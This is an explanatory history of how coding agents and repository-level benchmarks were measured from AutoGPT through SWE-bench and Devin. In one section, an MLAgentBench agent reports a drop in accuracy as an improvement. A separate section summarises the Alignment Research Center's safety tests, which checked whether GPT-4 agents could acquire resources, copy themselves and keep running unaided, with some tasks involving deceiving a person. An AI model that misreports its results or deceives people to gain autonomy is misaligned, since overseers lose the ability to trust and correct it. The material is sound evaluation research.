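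The most common complaint about AutoGPT was that it got stuck repeating the same subtask. It also drifted away from what the user had asked for. Developers mostly blamed its memory. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, thought the limited context window made it "go off the rails". AutoGPT more likely lost track of what it had already tried than of its goals. The record of past attempts had to compete for space in the prompt, while LangChain's version, at least, sent the goals to the model again at every step.

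Cost was another problem, since every step required a new call to GPT-4. The cheapest version cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. A step with 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost $0.21, and an agent stuck in a loop for 50 such steps would cost $10.50. *Auto-GPT*'s README said that a full day of development could easily cost $20.

### The first success rates

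In June 2023 Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, published some of the first success rates for AutoGPT, and named the lack of benchmarks as one reason why its abilities were uncertain. They used the same two environments as ReAct:

| Model in AutoGPT | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
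| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna, an open model, failed every WebShop task because it could not produce replies in the required format. GPT-4 did far better than the other models in ALFWorld, so the quality of the model mattered a great deal. GPT-4 bought something in 68% of WebShop tasks, but only about a third of those purchases were correct.

GPT-4 scored lower on both benchmarks than ReAct had reported for PaLM the year before (40% on WebShop and 71% on ALFWorld), even though GPT-4 was the stronger model on most tests. The comparison is rough. With only 50 WebShop tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, and PaLM's 71% was the best of six attempts, which averaged 57%. ReAct's ALFWorld prompts also contained complete solutions to games of the same type, while Yang and colleagues gave only short examples of how to use each command. They had found that AutoGPT did poorly with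 instructions alone. Both findings fit the later argument that ReAct depended on similar examples, and they suggest that AutoGPT was worse than the table implies when ordinary users ran it without examples.

### How errors compound

Even a fairly reliable model can fail most of the time at a long job. If a job needs n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without an error is pⁿ. A model with a 95% success rate per step would finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time and a 100-step job about 0.6% of the time. To finish the 20-step job half the time, it would need a success rate of about 96.6% per step.

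The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the job. Real agents violate all three assumptions. If an agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 97.5% and it finishes 60% of its 20-step jobs. Errors may also cluster in certain jobs. If the agent makes no errors on half of its jobs and succeeds at 90% of steps on the other half, its average success rate per step is still 95%, but it completes 56% of its jobs.

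The 36% figure illustrates why correction matters so much, but it shouldn't be read as an estimate for AutoGPT. AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to criticise its own work, but the same model that had made a mistake then had to find it, often with the mistake still in the prompt. Mistakes in code can be easier to catch because running it can produce an error message or a failed test. Gizmodo described how one developer used this on 8 April with an agent inspired by BabyAGI. The user wrote the tests, and the agent kept revising its code until they passed.

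### A new use of models, without competence

By early April 2023, anyone with access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service could give it a goal and let it write and run code in a loop. For most people, this was a new way to use language models. The evidence from that spring on how well it worked was mostly negative: poor reviews, a few anecdotes and, by June, low success rates on shopping and household games.

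The length of the delay in measurement depends on this distinction. The delay began in March 2023 if it is counted from the first public use, or in October 2022 if ReAct counts. It began later if it is counted from when agents could reliably repair real software, but nobody could date that point without a test. The Alignment Research Center had run safety tests of GPT-4 in a loop, but there was little other evidence until AutoGPT's developers built their own benchmark later in 2023. Goals like "Increase net worth" could not be used to measure agents because they have no agreed end point and no tests to pass.

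## 2023: Partial tests of agents and of whole repositories

By the time AutoGPT appeared, some researchers already thought that single functions were too narrow a test. During 2023 they released some benchmarks that drew on whole repositories and others that let a model act in a loop, but the best known did only one or the other. Meanwhile, the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, tested agents for dangerous abilities, with people supervising and grading each run.

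### Filling gaps in real repositories

Programmers often use functions from other files in the same project, and a model given only the current file has to guess their names and inputs. Three benchmarks from 2023 tested whether models could use the other files. In each, researchers removed some code from a real project and had the model write the missing code.

The earliest was RepoEval, introduced in *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It uses 14 Python repositories created in 2022, because the training data of the tested models ended in 2021. The model must fill in a single line in 1,600 tasks, a call to one of the project's own functions in another 1,600, and a whole function body of 3 to 30 lines in 373. The grader compares lines and calls with the original text, but checks function bodies by running the project's own unit tests.

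A repository rarely fits in a prompt, so the RepoCoder program cuts it into snippets and picks those that share the most tokens with the lines just before the missing code. These snippets tend to resemble those lines more than the missing code itself. RepoCoder therefore has the model write a first attempt, searches again with that attempt, and has the model write a new version. With GPT-3.5, the share of function bodies that passed their tests rose from 23.3% with the current file alone to 38.3% after one search and 42.6% after two. Searching with the real missing code also gave 42.6%, so a better search query would probably not have helped. The best scores for completing lines and calls were 57.0% and 49.6%.

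In June, *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) tested how well models predict the next line of a Python or Java file. In the full version of the task, the system first has to choose useful snippets from about 25 candidates in other files. The best set-up, which used Codex, reproduced the line exactly in 37.1% of Python cases and 41.8% of Java cases. But Codex scored 33.2% and 40.4% without any other files, because many of the lines need nothing from them. RepoBench's averages therefore mostly reflect how well a model continues the current file. The snippets helped more where a Python line used imported code for the first time in its file, raising the score from 26.8% to 32.1%.

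Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *CrossCodeEval* from gaps in code that depend on other files. To find these gaps, their program replaced each class or function imported from the same project with an empty one, then checked which names in the file had become undefined, since only another file could supply them. They also removed any example that a small model could complete from the current file. This left about 10,000 examples in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, completed 8.8% of the Python examples exactly when given only the current file and 15.7% when also given snippets from other files. The best score in any language was 19.1%, by GPT-3.5 on Java.

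Like BLEU, exact matching understates what the models could do, but the problem is less serious for one line than for a whole program, because a line has fewer correct versions. Both RepoBench and CrossCodeEval stayed in use as tests of code completion, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports results on both. But completion is one of the easier repository tasks, because the benchmark specifies the file and the exact position, and the model never runs the program or decides whether it has finished.

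### Defects4J, an older collection of real bugs

Software engineering researchers had been collecting real bugs with tests for years. In 2014, nine years before SWE-bench, René Just, Darioush Jalali and Michael Ernst released Defects4J, which contained 357 bugs from five open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty version of the project, the fixed version and at least one fail-to-pass test. Its main users worked on automated program repair, the study of programs that generate patches for bugs.

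Early repair programs did badly. Martinez and colleagues, in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three of them on 224 Defects4J bugs. The programs produced patches that passed the tests for 47 bugs, but after reading the patches, the researchers judged only nine bugs correctly repaired. Language models did much better. In April 2023, the same spring as AutoGPT, Xia and Zhang reported in *Keep the Conversation Going* that ChatGPT had correctly fixed 162 of 337 Defects4J bugs when a program repeatedly returned the test failures to it. The bugs came from real projects, but each selected bug lay within a single function, and the model did not have to find that function in the repository.

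Language-model researchers did not make Defects4J their standard test, partly because they worked mostly in Python. BugsInPy, a collection of 493 bugs from 17 Python projects, had been available since 2020 but did not become a standard either. Both were harder to set up than HumanEval, which is one small file, because each bug needs an old version of a project with matching versions of its libraries. The projects were also too large for the context windows of the time, and the fixes had been public for years, which made contamination likely.

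None of these obstacles seems decisive, since researchers adopted SWE-bench even though it had all of them except the programming language. Two other differences probably mattered more. Repair researchers usually started from a failing test and often checked patches by hand, whereas SWE-bench starts from a written issue, which is a natural prompt for a language model, and grades the result automatically. The two fields also published in different places and had different habits. By 2023 every developer of a language model reported a HumanEval score, and a developer who reported a Defects4J score would have had few others to compare it with.

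### Acting on databases, websites and small programs

Another set of benchmarks let models act, see the result and act again. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) placed existing collections of coding problems in sandboxes where a model could run commands. It has 200 tasks on the Linux command line, 1,034 database questions and 117 of MBPP's Python problems. For the command-line and database tasks, the grader compares the final output with that of a reference solution, and for the command-line tasks it also checks which files have changed. John Yang, the lead author, later helped create SWE-bench.

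The effect of feedback could be very large:

| GPT-4 in InterCode | One attempt | Up to ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 9.1% | 73.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.0% | 48.5% |

Part of the database gain probably came from looking up table and column names, which a model with one attempt apparently had to guess. Yang and colleagues report that extra turns still helped greatly when the model had these names from the start.

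The ten-turn scoring was also lenient because each run ended as soon as the grader accepted an answer, whereas in ordinary use an agent has to judge for itself when it has finished. When GPT-3.5 had to decide this using the ReAct format, it solved 20.5% of the command-line tasks, compared with 46.5% when the grader ended the run. On the database questions it did better with ReAct, solving 58.7% compared with 47.3%. The prompts also differed, so the effect of the stopping rule can't be separated from the effect of the prompts.

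In August, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) noted that agents lacked a standard benchmark despite the public excitement about AutoGPT and BabyAGI. It tested 27 models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game, and the shop and household games that researchers had already used for ReAct and AutoGPT. Each environment has its own automatic score. GPT-4 came first in six of the eight. It completed 42.4% of the 144 command-line tasks and 32.0% of the 300 database tasks, compared with 36.7% of the database tasks for GPT-3.5.

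Some of these failures had little to do with databases. Across all the models, 53% of database runs ended because the model replied in the wrong format, and the rules allowed no second try. The set-up also affected scores in the household game. GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of 50 games in AgentBench, compared with 48.5% of 134 games in the AutoGPT test two months earlier. The two tests used different samples, prompts and scaffolds.

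*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents in a web browser, using working copies of an online shop, a forum, a shop's management system and GitLab, a site for hosting code. The researchers ran these sites on their own computers, so they could reset every site to the same state before each run. The 812 tasks include finding the date of a past purchase and updating a project's description page. For tasks that change something, a program inspects the site afterwards, so any way of reaching the right result counts. For questions, the grader looks for the right answer in the reply, and GPT-4 judges answers with many possible wordings.

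The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, and human testers completed 78.24%. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that described agent evaluation as in its infancy, gives the best score as 10.59%, probably from an earlier version of the WebArena paper. Some of the human failures were due to faulty tasks. According to *WebATLAS* (2025), many of the tasks are impossible to perform, and researchers later adopted a checked subset of 165. WebArena's GitLab site contained real projects, but agents worked on them through web pages and did not have to repair the code.

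MLAgentBench was the benchmark closest to ordinary programming. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) gave agents 15 machine-learning tasks, such as improving a program that classifies images. The agents could read and edit files, run Python scripts and inspect the results. For most tasks, a program scored the final predictions, and a run succeeded if it beat the starting program's average result by more than 10%. GPT-4 succeeded almost 90% of the time on one well-known dataset of scientific papers, but never on a new research challenge to train a language model on a small amount of text.

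Huang and colleagues also ran AutoGPT with Claude as its model. It did much worse than their own agent on five of the tasks, and both agents scored close to zero on most of the others. Some agents did not report their own results reliably. In one run, an agent described an accuracy of 26.35% as an improvement, even though the original figure of 51.80% was listed directly above. A user who reads only the agent's final message may miss such a mistake, which an automatic grader catches.

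MLAgentBench's projects were mostly small, often a starting script and some data, so it barely tested whether an agent could find a fault among thousands of files. Scores were still low when Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024), in *MLAgentBench*, reduced the set to 13 tasks and reported a best average success rate of 37.5%, for Claude 3 Opus. In October 2024 OpenAI extended this approach with *MLE-bench*, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle.

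### What the builders of agents measured

AutoGPT's developers published their own benchmark in the second half of 2023. It consisted of short challenges in areas such as coding, finding information and remembering facts. The easiest required an agent to write a particular word to a file, and harder ones required programs such as a noughts-and-crosses game. The benchmark checked the results by searching the agent's files for expected text or running tests on its code. It helped show whether a new version of AutoGPT had broken something, but the programs were small and the agent wrote them from scratch.

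Other developers used HumanEval, even for systems that did far more than write one function. Reflexion, a method from Shinn and colleagues, has a model write its own tests, run its code against them, describe what went wrong and try again. It scored 91% on HumanEval with GPT-4. MetaGPT assigns copies of a model to roles in a software company, such as product manager, architect and engineer, and scored 85.9%.

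HumanEval was inexpensive, familiar and automatic, but it could not show whether this extra machinery was worthwhile, because a problem that needs only one function leaves a product manager or an architect with almost nothing to do. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also unreliable, because GPT-4's reported scores varied widely. OpenAI had reported 67.0%, Shinn and colleagues used a figure of 80%, and the EvalPlus team measured 88.4% on the original tests. MetaGPT's result was 19 points above the lowest of these figures and more than 2 points below the highest.

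### Safety tests of agents

The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 in a loop before the model's public release. OpenAI described the trial in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in March 2023. The testers' program let GPT-4 run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether it could obtain money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep itself running without human help. They concluded from preliminary tests that it could not. However, they tested early versions without training them further for these tasks, and OpenAI noted that the final version had improved in ways that might affect the result.

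The centre's evaluation team, which later became METR, then published a fuller study. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, two using the released GPT-4, one using a pre-release version and one using Claude. Each agent attempted each of 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest tasks involved looking something up in a computer's files or on a website. The hardest were long projects that combined research, programming and the use of online services, and some involved deceiving a person. The team chose tasks it considered easier than surviving and spreading independently, so that failing them would imply that an agent could not do that either.

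A human overseer watched the agent in every run, checked actions that could affect the outside world before they went ahead, and sometimes simulated the outcome instead of letting the agent act. The overseers also corrected faults in the team's own software. When a model refused a task on ethical grounds, they edited out the refusal to measure its ability rather than its willingness. They gave the agents no other help. At the end, a person classified the run as complete, partially complete or not complete according to written criteria.

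The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. The only task that all four agents completed was a search for a password in a set of files. The agents often made sensible plans and carried out many individual steps, but could not get past unexpected difficulties. One agent ended up stuck in a loop on more than half of the tasks it failed to finish, a fault that AutoGPT's users had also reported. Others invented results or misread the cause of an error, for example by blaming a valid password for a fault in their own code.

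The team concluded that these agents were far from able to survive and spread on their own, but warned that the results set no upper limit on what the models could do. One finding supported this warning. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version, even though OpenAI's extra training had aimed to make it more helpful and less harmful. Training for one purpose could apparently improve an agent's other abilities. The team also could not rule out that the next generation of models would succeed, because it knew of no evidence that performance on such tasks rises smoothly with scale.

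The study's strengths were the opposite of HumanEval's. Its tasks were long and realistic, and one run took more than a hundred actions. But the agents attempted each task only once, so the results depended a lot on chance, and a person had to watch and grade each run, which made the test too much work to repeat for every new model. The team published its task descriptions and transcripts but kept the agents' code private, so other developers could not simply run the test and compare scores.

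### How the tests compare

In the table, "real repository" means the tasks use the code of an existing software project, and "execution" means the benchmark runs code or commands. "Multi-step action" means the system works in an agent loop. Defects4J has "optional" in that column because its users could repair a bug in one attempt or in a loop. SWE-bench also allowed both approaches when it appeared in October 2023.

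| Test | Real repository | Execution | Multi-step action | Automatic grading | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval | Yes | Function bodies only | No | Yes | Yes |
| RepoBench | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CrossCodeEval | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defects4J | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes, often with a manual check | Yes |
| InterCode | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AgentBench | No | Some environments | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the test set |
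| WebArena | Only through web pages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLAgentBench | Mostly small projects | Yes | Yes | Most tasks | Yes |
| AutoGPT's benchmark | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment Research Center's 12 tasks | No | Yes | Yes | No | Tasks and transcripts only |

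## October 2023: How SWE-bench was built and what models first scored

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench on 10 October 2023, a little over six months after AutoGPT appeared. Their paper opens by saying that language models "have outpaced our ability to evaluate them effectively". They argued that a good benchmark must be too hard for existing models but easy to grade, and that coding suits this purpose because unit tests can check answers automatically. Defects4J had already combined real projects with tests. SWE-bench added written issues as task descriptions, collected tasks with little human work, and placed no limits on how a model could find and repair the fault.

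### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The team chose 12 open-source projects from a list of the most downloaded Python packages in August 2023. It preferred popular projects because they tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more tests. It collected all 93,139 of their pull requests from GitHub.

The first filter used only the attributes of each pull request. It kept those that the project's maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed a file with a word such as "test" in its path, a sign that the contributor had added tests for the fix. The team's program identified resolved issues from phrases such as "fixes #24" in the title, description or commit messages. The repair of `split_bill` in the expense program would have qualified if the volunteer had mentioned the issue's number. This filter left 11,407 candidates.

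The program then divided each pull request in two. Changes to files with "test" in their path became the tests, and all other changes became the gold patch. The issue's title and description became the problem statement. The team left out comments written after work on the fix had begun, because they could give away the solution.

The second filter ran the code, which required a working copy of each project as it had been at the time, with the right versions of Python and the libraries it used. The team worked out by hand how to install each release version of each project, because setting up every task separately would have taken too much work and a single set-up per project would have failed on older code. For each candidate, the team's software installed the old code, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. It discarded the candidate if any of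 these steps could not be completed or if no test went from failing to passing.

The software also discarded candidates whose first test run produced errors suggesting that a test called something that did not exist yet. Suppose the volunteer had moved the bill-splitting arithmetic into a new function called `share_out_cents` and written a test that called it by name. Someone who had read only the user's complaint would not know that name, so even a correct repair would fail the test.

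| Project | Purpose | Pull requests | After first filter | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Building web applications | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | Symbolic mathematics | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Sphinx | Creating documentation | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| Matplotlib | Drawing charts | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| pytest | Running tests | 5,147 | 750 | 119 |
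| xarray | Labelled arrays of data | 3,416 | 812 | 110 |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| Pylint | Checking code for errors | 3,848 | 787 | 57 |
| Requests | Sending web requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 1,004 | 203 | 22 |
| Flask | Small web applications | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| Total | | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

The second filter removed four-fifths of the remaining candidates. Django supplies 37% of the final tasks, and Django and SymPy together supply more than half. A system's score therefore depends heavily on how well it handles these two projects, while Flask's 11 tasks can change the score by at most half a percentage point. The team also released 225 practice tasks from six other projects so that developers could adjust their systems without using the real test tasks.

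### The size of a task

The average task has a 195-word issue, a codebase of 438,000 lines, and a fix that changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. A few very large tasks raise some of these averages. The longest issue has 4,477 words, and the largest fix changes 5,888 lines.

The typical task is smaller. The median issue has 140 words, and the median fix changes about 15 lines in a single function. The codebases are still large, with a median of just under 1,900 files and about 400,000 lines.

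### The scoring rule

A system submits its answer as a patch. The grading program resets the project to its state before the real fix, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request and applies the system's patch. It then runs every test in the test files that the pull request had changed. Write F for the task's fail-to-pass tests and P for its pass-to-pass tests. The score is then

```text
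resolved = 1   if the patch applies and every test in F and P passes
resolved = 0   otherwise
```

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so a patch that passes 50 of 51 tests scores the same as no patch. A test missing from the results counts as failed. The program ignores tests that failed both before and after the real fix, and tests that the real fix broke.

Many patches failed before any test could run. A patch has to give line numbers and copy a few unchanged lines around each edit to show where the edit belongs, and models often got these details wrong. When a patch did not apply, the grading program removed unnecessary surrounding lines, recalculated the line numbers and tried once more. If the second try failed, the task scored zero.

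A task has 9.1 fail-to-pass tests on average, but the median is one, and only 40% of tasks have two or more. For most tasks, then, a single test determines whether the system has fixed the reported problem. The median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51. When Anthropic's Claude 2 was given the right files in the first experiments, these tests ruled out 26 patches that passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke something else. Counting those patches as successes would have raised its total from 110 tasks to 136. The pass-to-pass tests cannot catch everything, though, because they come only from the test files that the original contributor edited.

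Reliable grading also depends on installing the same software every time. SWE-bench's maintainers made major repairs to the grading program in April 2024. In June they moved it to Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs, so that tests run the same way on different computers.

### One task from issue to verdict

Sphinx, one of the 12 projects, turns descriptions written inside Python code into manuals and web pages. Its Napoleon extension handles descriptions that use headings such as "Parameters" for a function's main inputs and "Other Parameters" for less common ones. The `napoleon_use_param` setting is on by default and gives each input its own entry. When it is off, all the inputs go into one combined list, according to sphinxcontrib-napoleon's documentation, *sphinxcontrib.napoleon package*.

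The task sphinx-doc__sphinx-8713 began with a user's complaint that Napoleon did not format "Other Parameters" properly when the setting was on. The issue was unusually helpful because it included code to reproduce the problem and the source code that the user suspected of causing it.

Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, an open model that they had trained to write patches. The prompt contained the issue, some instructions, an example of a patch and the full text of the code that the real fix had changed, for a total of 1,558 lines or 20,882 tokens. SWE-Llama found the right function, `_parse_other_parameters_section`, and changed it. In simplified form, its version and the real fix compare as follows:

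```python
# SWE-Llama's version
return separate_entries(fields)

# The real fix
if config.napoleon_use_param:
    return separate_entries(fields)
else:
    return combined_list(fields)
```

SWE-Llama solved the problem the user described, but its code behaved as if the setting were always on. The human programmer copied the approach of the function that handles ordinary parameters, which already checked the setting correctly.

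The grading program then ran the tests. One of them, `test_parameters_with_class_reference`, generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. SWE-Llama's version failed the comparison, so the task counted as unresolved. A programmer might have caught the mistake by turning the setting off and looking at the result, but SWE-Llama could not run code.

### One prompt and one patch

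The benchmark does not restrict how a system works on a task. An agent could search the files, run the program and write its own tests. According to Epoch AI's description of the later Verified subset, the system receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the gold patch or the tests that came with it.

Jimenez and colleagues deliberately started with a much simpler setup. They put the issue and a selection of files into one prompt, and the model had one attempt to write a patch, without running code or revising its work. It always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

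The average codebase was far too big for any model's context window, so the team used two methods to choose which files to include.

The first was BM25, a standard keyword search method. It ranks files by the words they share with the issue and gives more weight to words that are rare across the project. The team added each file's path to its text, because users sometimes mention a file by name. The program then took files from the top of the ranking until the prompt reached a set limit. This method works well if the issue uses the same words as the faulty code. Given a complaint about a "statement" in the expense program, BM25 would probably pick the file that prints statements and could easily miss the one that contains `split_bill`.

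The other method, which the team called the "oracle", supplied exactly the files that the real fix had changed. A programmer starting work on an issue would not know which files to change, so the team treated the oracle results as a way to study the models rather than as realistic scores. Even the oracle could leave out important files, such as one that used the code being changed.

The team tested three commercial models, Claude 2, GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5, and two sizes of its own model, SWE-Llama, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It made SWE-Llama because CodeLlama, the only open family of models that could handle such long prompts, usually answered with placeholders or unrelated code. The team collected 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 other Python projects and trained CodeLlama on the roughly 10,000 that were short enough. Using separate projects kept the benchmark's own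 solutions out of this additional training.

### The first scores

The "applied" columns give the share of tasks for which the model produced a patch that the computer could apply.

| Model | BM25: resolved | BM25: applied | Oracle: resolved | Oracle: applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 43.07% | 4.80% | 62.82% |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 0.70% | 53.62% | 3.97% | 66.78% |
| SWE-Llama 7B | 0.70% | 51.74% | 3.01% | 65.52% |
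| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 26.33% | 0.52% | 21.80% |
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 14.83% | 1.74% | 34.00% |

Claude 2's headline score of 1.96% means it resolved about 45 of the 2,294 tasks. To save money, the team ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the benchmark, or 574 tasks. It resolved none of them, though it had solved 67% of HumanEval in OpenAI's own test seven months earlier. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, since Claude 2 resolved 13 of the same 574 tasks.

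Much of GPT-4's trouble was with the patch format. Only 85 of the 573 patches it wrote in the BM25 test could be applied, and 59 of those needed automatic repair first. About 1 in 22 of Claude 2's applied patches resolved its task. At that rate, GPT-4's 85 patches would have resolved about four tasks, so formatting probably explains most of the gap between the two models. Patches were still the better format, at least for Claude 2, whose oracle score fell from 4.8% to 2.2% when the team had it rewrite whole files.

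The oracle files fitted into ChatGPT-3.5's context window for only 58.1% of tasks, compared with 96.4% for Claude 2. Every task that did not fit counted as a failure, so ChatGPT-3.5 produced fewer usable patches with the oracle files than with the files BM25 selected, which always fitted.

SWE-Llama nearly matched Claude 2 when given the right files but did much worse when BM25 chose the files. This is likely because the team had trained it only on prompts containing exactly the files that needed changing, so it had learned to edit every file in the prompt. Most of the files BM25 chose needed no change.

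The two best models often succeeded on different tasks. With the oracle files, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and the larger SWE-Llama resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did. Together they resolved about 163, or 7.1% of the benchmark. Results also varied between projects. Claude 2 resolved 15.9% of the tasks from Requests, which has the smallest codebase of the 12, and none of the 22 from seaborn. Some issues, including about a third of those from Matplotlib, relied on pictures that the models could not see.

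### Why more code did not help

BM25 often failed to find the right files. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, it found none of them in almost half of the tasks. A higher limit let in more of the right files, but scores went down:

| Prompt limit | No right file found | All right files found | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 65% | 26% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 tokens | 49% | 40% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
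| 50,000 tokens | 42% | 46% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the additional code made it harder for the models to find the relevant part. When Claude 2 was given the oracle files, its score also fell as prompts got longer.

Claude 2's headline score of 1.96% came from the lowest limit, where about two thirds of the prompts contained none of the files that the real fix had changed. If all its successes came from the remaining third, it resolved about 5.6% of those tasks, slightly more than its oracle score of 4.8%. Search failures could therefore account for the whole difference between 1.96% and 4.8%. The tasks on which BM25 succeeded may also have been easier, for example because the issue named the file.

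To measure the distraction more directly, the team also ran models on shortened oracle files, which kept only the changed lines and 15 lines on either side. Claude 2 rose from 4.8% to 5.9%, ChatGPT-3.5 from 0.5% to 1.1%, and GPT-4 to 3.4%. The paper gives GPT-4's earlier score as 1.3% in one passage and 1.74% in its tables, and the second figure matches the count of 10 tasks out of 574. The shorter files also let more tasks fit into the context window, so ChatGPT-3.5 could attempt 1,811 tasks instead of 1,262.

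Claude 2 failed 94% of the tasks even when almost all the searching had been done for it, so finding the right place was only part of the problem. One failure involved Astropy's reader for a type of data file that contains commands such as "READ SERR 1 2". The reader accepted these commands only in capitals, and a user asked for it to accept lower case as well. Claude 2 changed the capitals to lower case in the pattern that recognised the commands, so the reader now rejected capitals instead. The patch failed the new test and also broke tests that had passed before, so running the existing tests would have exposed the mistake.

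Most unsuccessful patches were not close to working. The team classified 1,078 of Claude 2's patches from the oracle test by their effect on the tests:

| Effect of the patch | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved the task | 110 |
| Fixed the issue but broke something else | 26 |
| Passed some of the fail-to-pass tests | 35 |
| Passed no fail-to-pass test and broke nothing | 471 |
| Passed no fail-to-pass test and broke something | 436 |

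The models also wrote too little code. Claude 2's usable patches rarely changed more than one file and added 4.2 lines on average, compared with 12.0 in the human fixes for the same tasks.

### What the team claimed and conceded

Jimenez and colleagues said that SWE-bench closely reflected real programming work and allowed fair comparison of very different approaches, from a single long prompt to an agent that runs code. They also said they could keep adding tasks from new pull requests, so that models could be tested on issues more recent than their training data. They did not think memorised solutions had seriously affected their first results, partly because most models scored about the same on issues from before and after 2023.

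The researchers acknowledged that all the tasks were in Python and that they had tried only the simplest methods. They wrote that they were "particularly excited about agent-based approaches" to finding the relevant code, and suggested that a model might do better if it could run its fix against existing tests before deciding whether to submit it. The low first scores therefore came from language models that answered in one step, and showed little about how well the agents of 2023 could repair software, because nobody had yet tried one on the benchmark.

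The team also warned that passing tests did not guarantee reliable code, because the models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. In one scikit-learn task, Claude 2 wrote its own function to convert data to the right type, although an existing function could have done so with one more argument. In a Requests task, SWE-Llama used a basic Python function where the project had its own version that handled additional cases. Both patches passed every test, but the team called the second one lucky and doubted that it would keep working. In one Django task, however, SWE-Llama made a much smaller change than the human programmer, which the team considered arguably more efficient, though less consistent with the surrounding code.

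ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation in January 2024, according to the benchmark's documentation by Jimenez and colleagues. Few developers had adopted the benchmark by then. Ofir Press, a member of the team, recalled in Forward Future's *Revolutionizing Programming with SWE-bench and SWE-agent* that the task seemed so hard that people were afraid to try it. Latent Space's *State of Code Evals After SWE-bench*, an interview with his colleague John Yang, describes the benchmark as mostly ignored until the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent Devin.

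### SWE-bench Lite

Cost was another obstacle. The GPT-4 version the team tested cost $0.06 per 1,000 input tokens, so sending one 27,000-token prompt for each of the 2,294 tasks would cost about $3,700. Testing an agent on all of them could cost many times more.

In March 2024 the team released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks from 11 of the 12 projects, with 23 more for practice. SWE-bench's website recommends it to developers who need to limit their computing costs. To select the tasks, the team removed any that

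- had an issue of fewer than 40 words;
- had an issue with images, outside links, or references to other issues, pull requests or specific versions of the code;
- had a gold patch that changed more than one file, or more than three separate blocks of lines;
- required creating or deleting a file;
- had tests that checked the text of error messages.

It then drew a sample from what remained.

According to the website, Lite preserves the full benchmark's range of difficulty while focusing on more self-contained bug fixes. These aims partly conflict, because one reason Jimenez and colleagues gave for creating SWE-bench was to test changes that have to fit together across several files, and Lite has none. Other rules made the tasks fairer, since a system can't follow a link it has no access to or guess the exact wording of an error message. Both kinds of rule probably raise scores, so a result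 on Lite is not comparable with one on the full benchmark.

A smaller test is also less precise. If a system scores 20%, the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 4.5 percentage points on Lite, compared with 1.6 on the full set. Two systems a few points apart on Lite could therefore be equally good. In August 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released the Verified subset, which superseded both the original test set and Lite, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

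## 2024: The first agents on SWE-bench and the length of the delay

The first published SWE-bench score for an agent came on 12 March 2024, five months after the benchmark's release, and belonged to Cognition's Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described an agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser, and reported a score of 13.86%, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system.

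### How Cognition tested Devin

Cognition explained its method three days later in a *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). To save time, it tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, and Devin resolved 79 of the 570 tasks. The sampling leaves a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

Devin received the text of the issue and a copy of the repository, and had up to 45 minutes per task. Cognition deleted all later changes from the repository's history and cut its link to GitHub so that Devin could not download the real fix. Devin might still have found the fix elsewhere on the web, so staff also read the successful runs and reported no copying.

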